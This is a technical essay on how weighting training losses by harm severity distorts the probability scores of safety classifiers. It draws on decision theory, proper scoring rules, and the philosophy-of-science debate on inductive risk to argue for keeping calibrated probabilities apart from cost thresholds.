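A request with a 5% chance of harm and a severity of 20 gets the same score, 0.51, as a request with a 51% chance of harm and a severity of 1, so someone who has only the score can't tell them apart. The alarm question could be an example of the first, and a remark that may or may not be an insult could be an example of the second.

Recalibration doesn't separate them either. Suppose the developer collects 1,000 labelled cases of each kind:

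| Kind of request | Cases | Harmful | Weighted score | Recalibrated score | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm questions | 1,000 | 50 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Possible insults | 1,000 | 510 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Both together | 2,000 | 560 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Platt scaling, or any other map from scores to frequencies, must replace every 0.51 with the same number, and the best choice is 0.28. The new score is perfectly calibrated on the pool as a whole, but it differs from each case's true probability by 23 percentage points.

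Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call this kind of error grouping loss. In their example, a cancer test is calibrated at 60% because 60% of the patients with that score have cancer, but the rate is 100% in one subgroup of those patients and 20% in another. For squared error, grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases that share a score. In the table above, it is 0.23², or 0.053. They found grouping loss in pretrained image and language networks, especially on data unlike the training data. Those networks gave different cases the same score because they hadn't learned to distinguish them. Severity weights can produce grouping loss even in a classifier that has learned everything there is to know about the requests.

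The remedy is to recalibrate within groups. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) replaces each score with the frequency of positives among cases with the same score in the same region of the input space. If the regions separate alarm questions from possible insults, a score of 0.51 becomes 0.05 for the alarm questions and stays at 0.51 for the insults.

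The paper tests this on hate-speech detection, with six pretrained models and 14 datasets. Isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases, improved decisions at least as much as any of the more elaborate methods that use only the score. Correcting by region takes little compute and can improve decisions further, but it gained less than fine-tuning or training a second model on top of the first. The study wasn't about severity weights, so the size of these gains may not carry over. The paper also proves that grouping loss matters most when the recalibrated score is close to the threshold. For instance, a filter with a threshold of 0.30 would let through all 1,000 possible insults with a score of 0.28, though half of them are harmful.

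The obvious groups for a severity-weighted classifier are bands of severity. The developer has to define them by how bad a request would be if it were harmful, which can be judged for benign requests too. If the bands used a rating that only harmful cases have, every case in the "severe" band would be harmful, and the observed frequency of harm would be 100% at every score. Narrow bands also contain few cases. At a 5% chance of harm, a band of 40 cases will contain about two harmful ones, and one more or fewer changes the estimated frequency by 2.5 percentage points.

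### A weight that depends on the classifier's own verdict

In *Risk-Calibrated Learning*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) train networks on medical images and multiply the log loss by a penalty that depends on both the true class and the class the network currently predicts. The penalty is 5 for calling a benign growth malignant, 20 for calling a malignant one benign, and 1 for correct predictions and for confusions between two benign or two malignant conditions. An ordinary class weight would also multiply the loss on malignant images that the network already classifies correctly.

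On photographs of skin lesions, one network trained this way missed 18.2% of malignant cases, compared with 25.7% for ordinary class weights and 39.1% for plain log loss. Switching from focal loss, another common alternative, cut misses from 121 to 56 but raised false alarms from 176 to 252. Despite its title, the paper reports no measure of calibration.

A version with two classes shows what should happen to the probability. Let B be the penalty on misses and A the penalty on false alarms, and let the verdict be "harmful" when the score is above 0.5. The expected loss has a different formula on each side:

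score below 0.5: −Bp ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

score above 0.5: −p ln q − A(1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Below 0.5, this is the loss with a fixed weight of B, which is lowest at a score of Bp/(Bp + 1 − p). That score is below 0.5 only if p is less than 1/(1 + B). For any larger p, the loss keeps falling as the score rises to 0.5. Above 0.5, the lowest point is at p/(p + A(1 − p)), which is above 0.5 only if p is greater than A/(1 + A). For any smaller p, the loss keeps falling as the score drops to 0.5. When p is between 1/(1 + B) and A/(1 + A), training therefore pushes the score towards 0.5 from both sides.

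With the paper's penalties of 20 and 5, this band runs from 4.8% to 83%. If a request has a 30% chance of harm and a score of 0.4, harmful cases have a weight of 20 and make up 90% of the weighted total, so training raises the score. Once the score reaches 0.6, benign cases have a weight of 5, the harmful share drops to 8%, and training lowers it again.

| True probability | Score with a fixed weight of 20 | Score with verdict-dependent penalties (B = 20, A = 5) |
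|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The fixed weight squeezes high probabilities together, but each still has its own score (0.988 for 0.80 and 0.994 for 0.90), so the inverse works. With the verdict-dependent penalties, the alarm question and a request that is harmful four times in five get the same score. Knowing A and B doesn't help separate them, and recalibration can only give the whole band its average frequency of harm. Networks learn from the slope of the loss, and the jump in the loss at 0.5 adds nothing to the slope on either side, even though the loss is lower just above 0.5 than just below it for probabilities above about 17%.

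Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates recommend their method for triage, with experts checking what it flags. Those experts would presumably want to see the most likely cancers first, but the loss works against that order within the band. Real networks don't reach the exact minimum, so some of the order may survive.

The abrupt switch at 0.5 is what destroys the probability, not the use of the model's own prediction as such. Focal loss multiplies the log loss by (1 − score of the correct class)^γ, which shrinks the loss smoothly as that score rises. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that focal loss isn't strictly proper. With two classes, it pulls scores towards 0.5. But the paper derives an exact formula that recovers the true probability from the score. With γ = 2, a score of 0.8 converts to 98%, and a score of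 0.3 to 9%.

Applying the formula to real image classifiers improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another. Charoenphakdee and colleagues attribute the worse result to large networks that had overfitted limited data and so hadn't learned the scores that minimise the expected loss. No such formula exists for the hinge loss, which support vector machines, an older method, use.

### What severity-weighted odds are good for

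When severity comes only from training labels, the odds of the score are

q/(1 − q) = s(x)p / (1 − p)

These are severity-weighted odds of harm. The numerator is the expected damage from allowing the request and the denominator is the expected damage from refusing it, both measured in units where refusing one legitimate user counts as 1. Elkan's rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected damage, so a filter should block when the ratio is above 1, which is when the score is above 0.5.

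The alarm question and the possible insult can therefore share a score without causing a filtering error, because blocking is barely worthwhile in both cases and for the same reason. An overseer with no severity estimate for new requests might even prefer the weighted score to an accurate probability, since the probability alone wouldn't be enough to decide whether to block. As with a fixed weight, the overseer could still raise the threshold if refusing legitimate users came to seem worse.

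In a review queue, however, a reviewer with time for one more case should take the one with the most expected damage, s(x)p, which isn't always the one with the highest score. A request with a 90% chance of harm and a severity of 2 scores 0.95, and its expected damage is 1.8. One with a 20% chance and a severity of 20 scores only 0.83, but its expected damage is 4. Ranking by score and ranking by expected damage give nearly the same order when every request has at most a few per cent chance of harm, because 1 − p is then close to 1.

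Other decisions need the probability itself. A developer who wants to estimate how many harmful requests got past the filter last month has to add up probabilities, because weighted scores would give far too high a total. Someone deciding whether to ban an account should know how likely the user is to have meant harm, because a 5% chance is a much weaker basis for an accusation than a 51% chance.

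## Why decision theory separates the probability from the threshold

Whether to block a request depends on how likely it is to be harmful and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, treats these as separate inputs. The probability depends on the evidence about the request, while how bad a mistake would be depends on who is deciding and what happens afterwards. A severity weight combines the two before anyone has decided how to use the classifier's score.

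### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Write F for the cost of a false alarm and M for the cost of a missed harm, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If a request has probability p of being harmful, blocking it costs (1 − p)F on average, because blocking is a mistake only when the request is legitimate. Letting it through costs pM. Blocking is therefore cheaper when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which rearranges to

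p > F / (F + M)

With costs of 20 and 1, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. The burglar-alarm request has an expected cost of 0.95 if blocked and 1.00 if let through. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so it would be the same whether both were measured in dollars or in hours of staff time.

Correct decisions can also bring gains or losses. Elkan gives a general version of the formula, in which F is how much worse it is to block a legitimate request than to allow it, and M is how much worse it is to allow a harmful request than to block it. His example is a credit-card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, since it may prevent further fraud or lead to an arrest, while approving one loses the full amount. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance, and approving one earns 2% of its value. For a $1,000 payment, F is 20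 + 20 = 40 and M is 1,000 + 20 = 1,020, so the bank should refuse when the chance of fraud is above 3.8%.

Elkan warns that people often measure such costs from inconsistent baselines. The costs published with a well-known German dataset of loan applicants include the profit a bank loses by rejecting a good customer, but not the profit it makes by accepting one. That mistake would distort the bank's accounts but not its threshold, which is a one-in-six chance of default either way. A safety team could make a worse mistake by counting each attack it stops as a gain of 20 and each attack it misses as a loss of 20. This would count the same harm twice, raising M to 40 and lowering the threshold from 4.8% to 2.4%.

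### Train first, apply the costs later

Elkan advises leaving the training data alone and applying the costs afterwards, because he argues that rebalancing the data achieves little. In a Bayesian classifier, adding harmful examples changes only the estimated base rate. A decision tree grows by choosing which feature to split the data on, and Elkan proved that under one splitting criterion this choice doesn't depend on the base rate. He argued that under other common criteria, the base rate usually has little effect.

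Pruning, which removes branches from a finished decision tree, depends on the base rate. When harmful cases are rare, a standard program often prunes the whole tree until it labels every case "safe". Elkan recommended leaving the tree unpruned and smoothing its probability estimates.

Neural networks can also estimate the probability first and have the threshold set afterwards, because the same probability can be used with any combination of costs. This doesn't show that a network learns equally well with and without weights. The software library scikit-learn supports this order with a tool that takes a classifier and searches for the threshold with the lowest cost, as defined by the user. In its example on card fraud, the cost depends on the amount of each transaction.

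The method does need reasonably accurate probabilities. Elkan notes that naive Bayesian classifiers tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so he advises their users to find the best threshold by experiment instead of relying on the formula. The methods in Margineantu's *Class Probability Estimation and Cost-Sensitive Classification Decisions* (2002) combine many decision trees to judge which side of the threshold a case falls on, without trying to improve the probabilities overall. On some tasks, they beat some of the best methods based on probabilities.

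A filter with one fixed threshold only needs the classifier's probability to fall on the correct side of that threshold. If a classifier gives 0.3 to a request with a 90% chance of harm, a filter with a 4.8% threshold will still make the right decision, but one with a 50% threshold will not.

### Counting the same cost twice

A developer can apply a cost ratio through the training data or through the threshold. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* reports Maloof's 2003 finding that copying examples of the rarer class gave virtually the same results as moving the threshold. A developer who does both therefore applies the cost ratio twice.

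Suppose one team trains a classifier with a severity weight of 20. A second team, which has heard that a missed harm is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, works out the correct threshold for a probability and sets it at 1/21. A score of 1/21 means weighted odds of 1 to 20. The weight has already multiplied the true odds by 20, so those are 1 to 400, and the filter blocks every request with more than a 1 in 401 chance of harm, or about 0.25%:

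| True probability | Weighted score | Cost of passing | Cost of blocking | Cheaper action | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.999 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.003 | 0.057 | 0.06 | 0.997 | Pass | Block |
| 0.01 | 0.168 | 0.20 | 0.99 | Pass | Block |
| 0.03 | 0.382 | 0.60 | 0.97 | Pass | Block |
| 0.05 | 0.513 | 1.00 | 0.95 | Block | Block |

The filter blocks requests as if a missed harm were 400 times as bad as a false alarm. If 100,000 requests each have a 1% chance of being harmful, it blocks them all, including about 99,000 legitimate ones. The developer considers a missed harm only 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so letting every request through would do the equivalent of about 20,000 false alarms' worth of damage, far less than the 99,000 false alarms the filter causes.

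A weight for rarity makes this worse. With the total weight of 520 from the earlier example, a threshold of 1/21 would block anything with more than a 1 in 10,401 chance of harm. Neither team would find the error by checking its own work, because each team's choice would have been correct if the other had not used costs.

### Passing, reviewing and blocking

Many systems can also send a request for review, which adds a second threshold. Suppose that letting a harmful request through costs 100, blocking a legitimate one costs 10, and a review costs 2. The reviewer always reaches the right verdict, so there is no further cost. Passing then has an expected cost of 100p, reviewing costs 2, and blocking has an expected cost of 10(1 − p):

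| Probability of harm | Pass | Review | Block | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 9.9 | Pass |
| 0.05 | 5 | 2 | 9.5 | Review |
| 0.50 | 50 | 2 | 5 | Review |
| 0.90 | 90 | 2 | 1 | Block |

Review has a lower expected loss than passing once p exceeds 0.02, where 100p equals 2. Blocking has a lower expected loss than review once p exceeds 0.8, where 10(1 − p) equals 2. Without reviewers, there would be a single threshold of 10/110, or about 0.091. With reviewers, the system should start acting below that probability but block only well above it.

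No single severity weight puts both the review boundary and the blocking boundary at a score of 0.5. The review boundary needs a weight of 49, and the blocking boundary needs 0.25, which would penalise missed harms less than false alarms. With a weight of 49 and one cut-off at 0.5, the system can't distinguish requests that need review from those it should block.

The developer could add a second cut-off at 0.995, which is the weighted score of a request with an 80% chance of harm. But the developer would need the true probability and the costs to calculate that cut-off, so the weighting saves no work. On a screen that showed two decimals, a 70% and an 80% chance of harm would also both appear as 0.99.

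The thresholds also move when the reviewers change. If fewer reviewers work at night and a review costs 5, it is worthwhile only between p = 0.05 and p = 0.5. Above a cost of about 9.1, it is never worthwhile. If a review still costs 2 but reviewers miss one harmful request in ten, the average cost rises to 2 + 10p, and blocking becomes the better choice at p = 0.4 instead of 0.8. A developer with calibrated scores can adjust to all these changes by recalculating two thresholds.

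### Overseers with different costs

One classifier may serve several products. A tutoring service for children might consider a missed harm 200 times as bad as a false alarm, a general chatbot 20 times, and a locksmiths' supplier twice. Their thresholds for blocking would then be 0.5%, 4.8% and 33%. If the classifier gives the burglar-alarm request a probability of 5%, that is far above the tutoring service's threshold and just above the chatbot's, so both should block it, while the supplier should answer.

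If the developer had built the tutoring service's ratio into the classifier's training and released only verdicts, the supplier would have to refuse the question, even though its own expected loss from refusing is almost ten times that from answering (0.95 against 0.10). The supplier could undo the weight in a weighted score if it knew the weight, but each customer would then have to remove someone else's losses before applying its own.

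The same applies to one overseer over time. If a missed harm becomes twice as bad after training, the chatbot's threshold should fall from 1/21 to 1/41, while the 5% estimate stays the same.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and the scientist's job

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether the person who estimates a probability should also judge the costs of error. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, held that scientists can't avoid judging those costs. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People would demand far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required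 for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had consciously asked the question.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require judging how bad a mistake would be, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. A doctor is deciding whether to inoculate a child, and a vet is deciding whether to inoculate a pet monkey. The probability may be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis will give one of them the wrong answer. The strictest standard would be too strict for everyone with less at stake. The scientist should give both of them the probability, or make a separate decision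 for each.

The tutoring service and the locksmiths' supplier are like the doctor and the vet. Jeffrey's argument supports giving them an unweighted probability if they can estimate how bad each kind of error would be for them. A customer that can't might be better off with a ready-made verdict, which corresponds to Jeffrey's other option, a separate decision for each case.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists should only report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability of p accepts the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so must again judge how much certainty is enough. Jeffrey replied briefly that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view, and admitted that his account looks little like ordinary science. For example,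 physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

Rudner's objection does apply to safety classifiers. A developer has to decide that it has tested the calibration well enough before it tells customers they can read scores as probabilities. Suppose it checks 100 requests that scored 0.02 and finds two harmful ones. A standard 95% interval for the true rate then runs from about 0.2% to 7%, so some of these requests may belong well inside the review band and others well outside it. Whether the developer should pay for another 1,000 labels depends on how bad a wrong decision would be.

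That is a reason to collect more evidence, however, not to report 51% when the best estimate is 5%. The philosopher Carl Hempel similarly argued in 1965 that value judgements help determine when to accept a hypothesis but can't count as evidence for or against it. Because a nerve agent could kill many people, a developer has good reason to block requests about it even when the probability of harm is low. But the number of people it could kill isn't evidence about whether a particular person asking about nerve agents wants to make one.

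### Can hedging keep values out?

Hempel called the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* extended the idea to steps before that decision, such as choosing a method, classifying the data and interpreting the results. In toxicology, for instance, a stricter test of statistical significance produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, which tend to make regulation of a chemical too weak. A laxer test has the opposite effect.

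Douglas repeats Rudner's objection in a later chapter, *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, and writes that, to her knowledge, his critics hadn't addressed it, although Jeffrey had done so briefly. She argues that estimating one's uncertainty "pushes the value judgments back one level but does not eliminate them". She also argues that scientists can't always make this estimate in practice. Studies of disease, for example, often take causes of death from death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows the error rates well enough to carry them through a calculation.

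*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) replies that scientists can weaken a claim until it is as secure as facts everyone takes for granted. They can give a range, or state what follows from a given assumption. If they know very little, they can say so. Betz's model for this is the guidance for authors of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which recommends a full probability distribution only when the evidence is good enough and weaker statements otherwise.

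Other philosophers doubt that this works in practice. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that the panel still has to "translate" its claims. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* attributes the problem partly to the form in which advisers have to communicate their results. Henschen's *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, however, defends Jeffrey and argues that Douglas and others have failed to refute him.

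The required form is a serious constraint for classifiers. A scientist can decline to give a number, but a classifier normally outputs one for every request, including requests unlike anything in its training data. A score of 0.05 could reflect thousands of similar cases or none. The developer would have to account for that uncertainty separately, perhaps by attaching an interval to each score or sending unfamiliar requests to review. How unfamiliar a request must be before it goes to review again depends partly on the consequences of each choice, so Douglas is probably right that some value judgement remains. But that judgement can be kept separate from the probability, so that overseers can see and change it.

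### Severity judgements in the labels

Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, applies the dispute to classifiers and argues against Jeffrey. In his example, a bank trains a model to approve or reject credit applications. How heavily the training should penalise each kind of error depends on how the bank weighs financial security against risk-taking, so value judgements help shape the model itself.

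But the model in this example outputs only approval or rejection. If it output a probability, the developer could train it without error costs and the bank could choose the threshold. Elkan recommended this division of labour, and Karaca draws on Elkan's paper for the table of error costs used in training.

Even an unweighted classifier would involve some value judgements. Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that people who look for values only in the data and the final decisions overlook choices made inside the algorithm. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg considers some such arguments too hasty, because designers often have good reasons that concern only the accuracy of what an algorithm learns. But he agrees that acting on those reasons involves value judgements. For example, a developer may have to choose between two strictly proper losses. The true probability minimizes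 the expected value of both, but a classifier too simple to represent that probability will make different errors under each, and the developer may prefer the loss whose errors fall far from the thresholds that matter.

Karaca identifies one step as free of social values, which is measuring how well a model's predictions match the labels in the test data. He acknowledges in a footnote that the labels themselves can contain value judgements. If they do, a classifier can match them perfectly and still give scores that reflect someone's view of severity.

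In Douglas's main example, a 1978 study, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Pathologists classified the same slides again in 1980 and 1990, and each evaluation produced different tumour counts. The paper industry asked seven experts to do the 1990 evaluation, and they settled the slides they disagreed on by majority vote. Their results led the state of Maine to relax its rules on dioxin. Pathologists risk leaving the public unprotected if they call every borderline slide harmless, and risk causing needless regulation if they call every one cancerous.

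Hiding the dose from the pathologists may not have kept such considerations out of their verdicts, because the livers of rats on the two higher doses showed other signs of poisoning that the pathologists could recognise. Most of the borderline slides came from those rats. The problem is worse for annotators who label requests for a safety classifier, because the severity of a request is usually obvious from its text. An annotator who marks doubtful questions about explosives as harmful "to be safe", but marks doubtful insults as harmless, is applying a severity weight by hand.

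Suppose a classifier gives the same score to 100 requests, of which five are clearly harmful, 85 are clearly harmless and ten are doubtful. The calibrated score is 0.05 if the annotators mark the doubtful requests harmless and 0.15 if they mark them harmful. Marking them harmful makes the odds 3.4 times as high, although the training loss contains no weight. A developer who applies a threshold of 1/21 to the higher scores will again count some of the severity twice.

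This distortion is harder to remove than a weight in the loss. The factor of 3.4 depends on the number of doubtful cases. In a group with one doubtful request instead of ten, it would be only 1.2, so no single correction works for both groups. A calibration test wouldn't reveal the distortion if the same annotators labeled the test data. The developer could avoid the distortion by asking annotators to record doubt as a separate label and rate severity in a separate question. It could then calculate how the probability changes when doubtful cases are treated differently.

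The choice of training examples can have a similar effect. A developer worried about explosives might commission ten times as many harmful examples on that topic as real traffic would provide. If the commissioned examples resemble real ones, this is equivalent to giving harmful requests about explosives a weight of 10. Recalibrating each topic on a sample of real traffic would correct this, but if cautious annotators labelled that sample, the corrected scores would still reflect their caution.

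## Training losses that carry costs and still reward the true probability

A developer can use harm severity in training and still keep it out of the predicted probability. Every classifier makes some errors, and severity can determine which ones the training loss penalizes most. Some losses do this and still have their lowest expected value at the true probability, so the scores need no correction afterwards.

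### Proper losses as mixtures of threshold decisions

If a filter blocks every request that scores above c, that threshold is right when a false alarm has a cost of c and a missed harm has a cost of 1 − c. For a threshold of 1/21, the costs are 1/21 and 20/21, a ratio of 1 to 20. These costs can also serve as a loss, with a penalty of 1 − c for a harmful request that scores below c and a penalty of c for a benign one that scores above c. Reporting the true probability minimises the expected loss, but so does any other score on the same side of c, so the loss is proper but not strictly proper.

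Now suppose many filters with different thresholds use the same score, and let v(c) be the importance of the filter with threshold c. A harmful request with score q slips past every filter whose threshold is above q. Every filter whose threshold is below q blocks a benign request with that score. Adding up the costs gives

L(q, 1) = ∫ from q to 1 of (1 − c) v(c) dc

L(q, 0) = ∫ from 0 to q of c v(c) dc

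Shuford, Albert and Massengill published a version of this result in 1966, and Schervish generalised it in 1989. Reid and Williamson (2009) state it as a theorem in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*: excluding some losses that are infinite everywhere or jump at the endpoints, a loss is proper exactly when it has this form. Such a loss is strictly proper if v is positive almost everywhere.

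Setting v(c) = 1 gives half the squared error, and v(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)) gives log loss. Even without a severity weight, log loss therefore has an importance of 22 at the chatbot's threshold of 1/21, over five times its importance of 4 at 0.5.

If the true probability is p, the slope of the expected loss is

(q − p) v(q)

For any positive v, this slope is negative when the score is below p and positive when it is above p. Changing v makes the expected loss curve steeper in some places and flatter in others, but its minimum stays at p.

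### Why a severity weight behaves differently

At a score of q, a harmful example pulls the score up with force (1 − q)v(q), and a benign example pulls it down with force q v(q). Because v multiplies both forces equally, they still balance at the true probability. A severity weight multiplies only the upward force, so the burglar-alarm request scores 0.51 instead of 0.05.

Applying the inverse afterwards removes this shift, but the weight leaves a second effect on training. Take log loss with a weight of w on harmful examples, and rewrite it in terms of the corrected score. The result is a proper loss with

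v(c) = w / [c(1 − c)(1 + (w − 1)c)]

A weight of 20 multiplies the importance that ordinary log loss gives each threshold by 20 near zero, 10.5 at 1/21, 1.9 at 0.5 and 1.1 at 0.9. Weighting and then inverting therefore shifts training mildly towards low thresholds. Komisarenko (2026), in *Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning*, similarly proves that focal loss combines a proper loss with a fixed, reversible map from probabilities to scores.

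### Concentrating on a threshold of 1/21

A developer can direct training much more sharply by choosing v directly. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, call this tailoring the loss, and propose a family of functions with two settings:

v(c) = c^(α−1) × (1 − c)^(β−1)

This has the shape of a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. Log loss corresponds to α = β = 0 and squared error to α = β = 1. When α and β are both positive, the mean is α/(α + β), so β = 20α puts it at 1/21. Larger values in the same ratio make the distribution narrower. With α = 2 and β = 40, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points.

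The effect is easiest to see in the extra expected loss from two mistakes. Here v is scaled so that its total is 1, and only comparisons within a column are meaningful:

| Mistake | Log loss | Squared error | Tailored loss (α = 2, β = 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability 0.08, score 0.02 | 0.053 | 0.0036 | 0.023 |
| True probability 0.80, score 0.30 | 0.534 | 0.25 | 0.000004 |

Log loss penalizes the second mistake ten times as heavily as the first. But a filter with a threshold of 1/21 blocks the second request despite the mistake, while the first mistake makes the filter pass a request it should block. The tailored loss penalizes the first mistake nearly 6,000 times as heavily as the second.

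The tailored loss makes the classifier less accurate at probabilities away from where v is concentrated. The loss is still strictly proper, since v is positive at every threshold between 0 and 1, but it rewards distinguishing a 30% from an 80% chance of harm so weakly that a classifier will hardly learn to do so from a finite training set. It would therefore poorly suit the system in the previous section that reviews requests above 2% and blocks them above 80%. Its developer would need a v with peaks at both thresholds, or two classifiers.

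The tailored loss also makes training harder. A new probe that starts by giving every request a score of 0.5 would barely learn, because for an error of the same size, the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds is over a billion times smaller at 0.5 than at 1/21. A developer could avoid this by training with log loss first and switching to the tailored loss later.

For a linear model, log loss has the further advantage of being convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. Buja and colleagues show that when a logistic curve turns the model's output into a score, losses in their family are convex only if α and β both lie between −1 and 0. That excludes every loss tailored in this way, and also squared error. They argue that the estimates can still be stable if the model's scores are less extreme than the true probabilities, and suggest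 shrinking all the coefficients except the intercept to encourage this. For neural networks with several layers, log loss is already non-convex, so switching to a tailored loss gives up less.

### When the model can't fit the truth

Tailoring the loss would not improve a classifier that had unlimited data and could represent every true probability. The best argument for tailoring is that a simpler model should make its unavoidable errors where they don't change decisions.

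Suppose a probe measures one feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true probability of harm is x³. The probe can only draw a straight line. The line with the lowest squared error is 0.9x − 0.2, with results below zero counted as zero. A loss concentrated tightly around 1/21 would instead favour a line that touches the curve where it crosses that threshold, at x = 0.36:

| Feature x | True probability | Line with lowest squared error | Line fitted near 1/21 |
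|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.07 | 0.023 |
| 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.062 |
| 0.6 | 0.216 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.61 | 0.26 |

With a threshold of 1/21, the squared-error line wrongly blocks requests with x between 0.28 and 0.36. The other line classifies all of these correctly, but gives a score of only 0.26 to requests that have an almost 75% chance of being harmful.

This example doesn't yet justify tailoring, because the developer could make exactly the same decisions as with the tailored line by raising the threshold on the squared-error line to 0.126. Recalibration would also recover the true probabilities, because both lines put the requests in the right order.

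With two features, a simple model can get the order wrong. Hand and Vinciotti gave an example in 2003 in which the probability rises with the angle around one corner of a square. In safety terms, let a be the amount of innocent context in a request and b the amount of suspicious content. The probability of harm depends only on their ratio. It is 0 when b is 0, a half when a and b are equal, and 1 when a is 0. For every threshold, the best boundary between passing and blocking is a straight line through the corner, but its slope changes with the threshold.

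A linear model trained with log loss has to compromise. Because the example is symmetrical, its score depends on b − a, so all its boundaries are parallel. Consider two requests:

| Request | Innocent context a | Suspicious content b | True probability | b − a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.16 | −0.15 |
| Long | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.34 | −0.40 |

A filter with a threshold of 0.3 should block only the long request, but the model gives the short one a higher score. Changing the threshold can't fix that, nor can any recalibration that preserves the order of the scores. A line with the right slope for this threshold, b = 0.51a, separates the two correctly. Buja and colleagues simulated 4,000 points from the staircase and found that the boundary from a loss tailored to 0.3 came close to this line, while the boundary from log loss stayed roughly parallel to the line for a threshold of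 0.5.

At each step of fitting, Hand and Vinciotti's method gave extra weight to cases with estimates near the threshold. Buja and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising a proper loss whose v is a bell curve around the threshold. Vinciotti and Hand report that a "local" method of building credit scorecards outperformed standard methods on real banking data.

The gains on medical data were modest. Buja and colleagues predicted diabetes from the records of 724 patients, using a linear model and a loss tailored to a threshold of 0.9. They split the data at random 400 times, fitted ordinary logistic regression on half of the splits and the tailored version on the other half, and compared the cost of errors on the held-out patients. The improvement was clear at a threshold of 0.95 and of borderline statistical significance at 0.9, but the tailored version did slightly worse at 0.5.

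*Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* (Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, 2025) proves a version of the argument for linear models, in cases where some linear boundary makes the best possible decisions. If one kind of error is worse than the other, a model trained with a symmetric proper loss such as log loss can miss that boundary whatever threshold the developer chooses. The theorem doesn't cover asymmetric proper losses, so it isn't an argument against tailoring.

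The losses that the paper proves will find the best boundary, under some technical conditions, are piecewise linear losses built from the cost table, such as a weighted hinge loss. They optimize the verdict directly and don't produce probabilities. Severity-weighted log loss has no such guarantee, and the paper gives a case in which it also misses the best boundary. Someone can therefore accept the limited-model argument without concluding that severity weights are the solution.

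In their main experiments, Finocchiaro and colleagues trained linear models on 500 examples in each of 100 runs and averaged the results. On German credit data, where one error cost five times as much as the other, the average cost was 0.796 with log loss and a standard threshold. Searching for a better threshold reduced it to 0.685, and the piecewise linear loss reduced it to 0.625, so the threshold search alone achieved about two thirds of the improvement. On two tasks with three classes, searching for thresholds slightly raised the average cost, and on one of them, diabetes, the differences between all the methods were within the margin of error.

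The gap narrowed when a four-layer network replaced the linear models. Buja and colleagues had likewise expected flexible models to gain little from tailoring the loss. Among safety classifiers, a linear probe is therefore the most likely to benefit, and a fine-tuned guard model the least likely.

### When the costs are uncertain

A developer rarely knows exactly how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm. If it is confident only that the ratio is between 10 and 50, the right threshold could be anywhere from 2% to 9%. Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, treat the two costs as random quantities and ask what a classifier's average cost would be if its threshold always matched the actual costs.

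The result is a proper loss, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the score. The function v(c) is the probability density of the threshold c, multiplied by the average total of the two costs when c is the right threshold. So v represents the developer's beliefs about costs. A developer who thinks thresholds near 5% are most likely should use a v that peaks there, and one who is less sure should use a wider v. If the two costs vary independently and follow Gamma distributions with the same scale, the threshold has a Beta distribution, which gives Buja and colleagues' family of losses.

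It seems to follow that a developer should train with the loss that matches its beliefs about costs. Experiments in Komisarenko's thesis tested this by comparing 63 Beta losses under 99 distributions of costs. Neural networks were trained to distinguish pairs of similar classes in small photographs and pictures of clothing, with enough noise added to keep accuracy below 90%.

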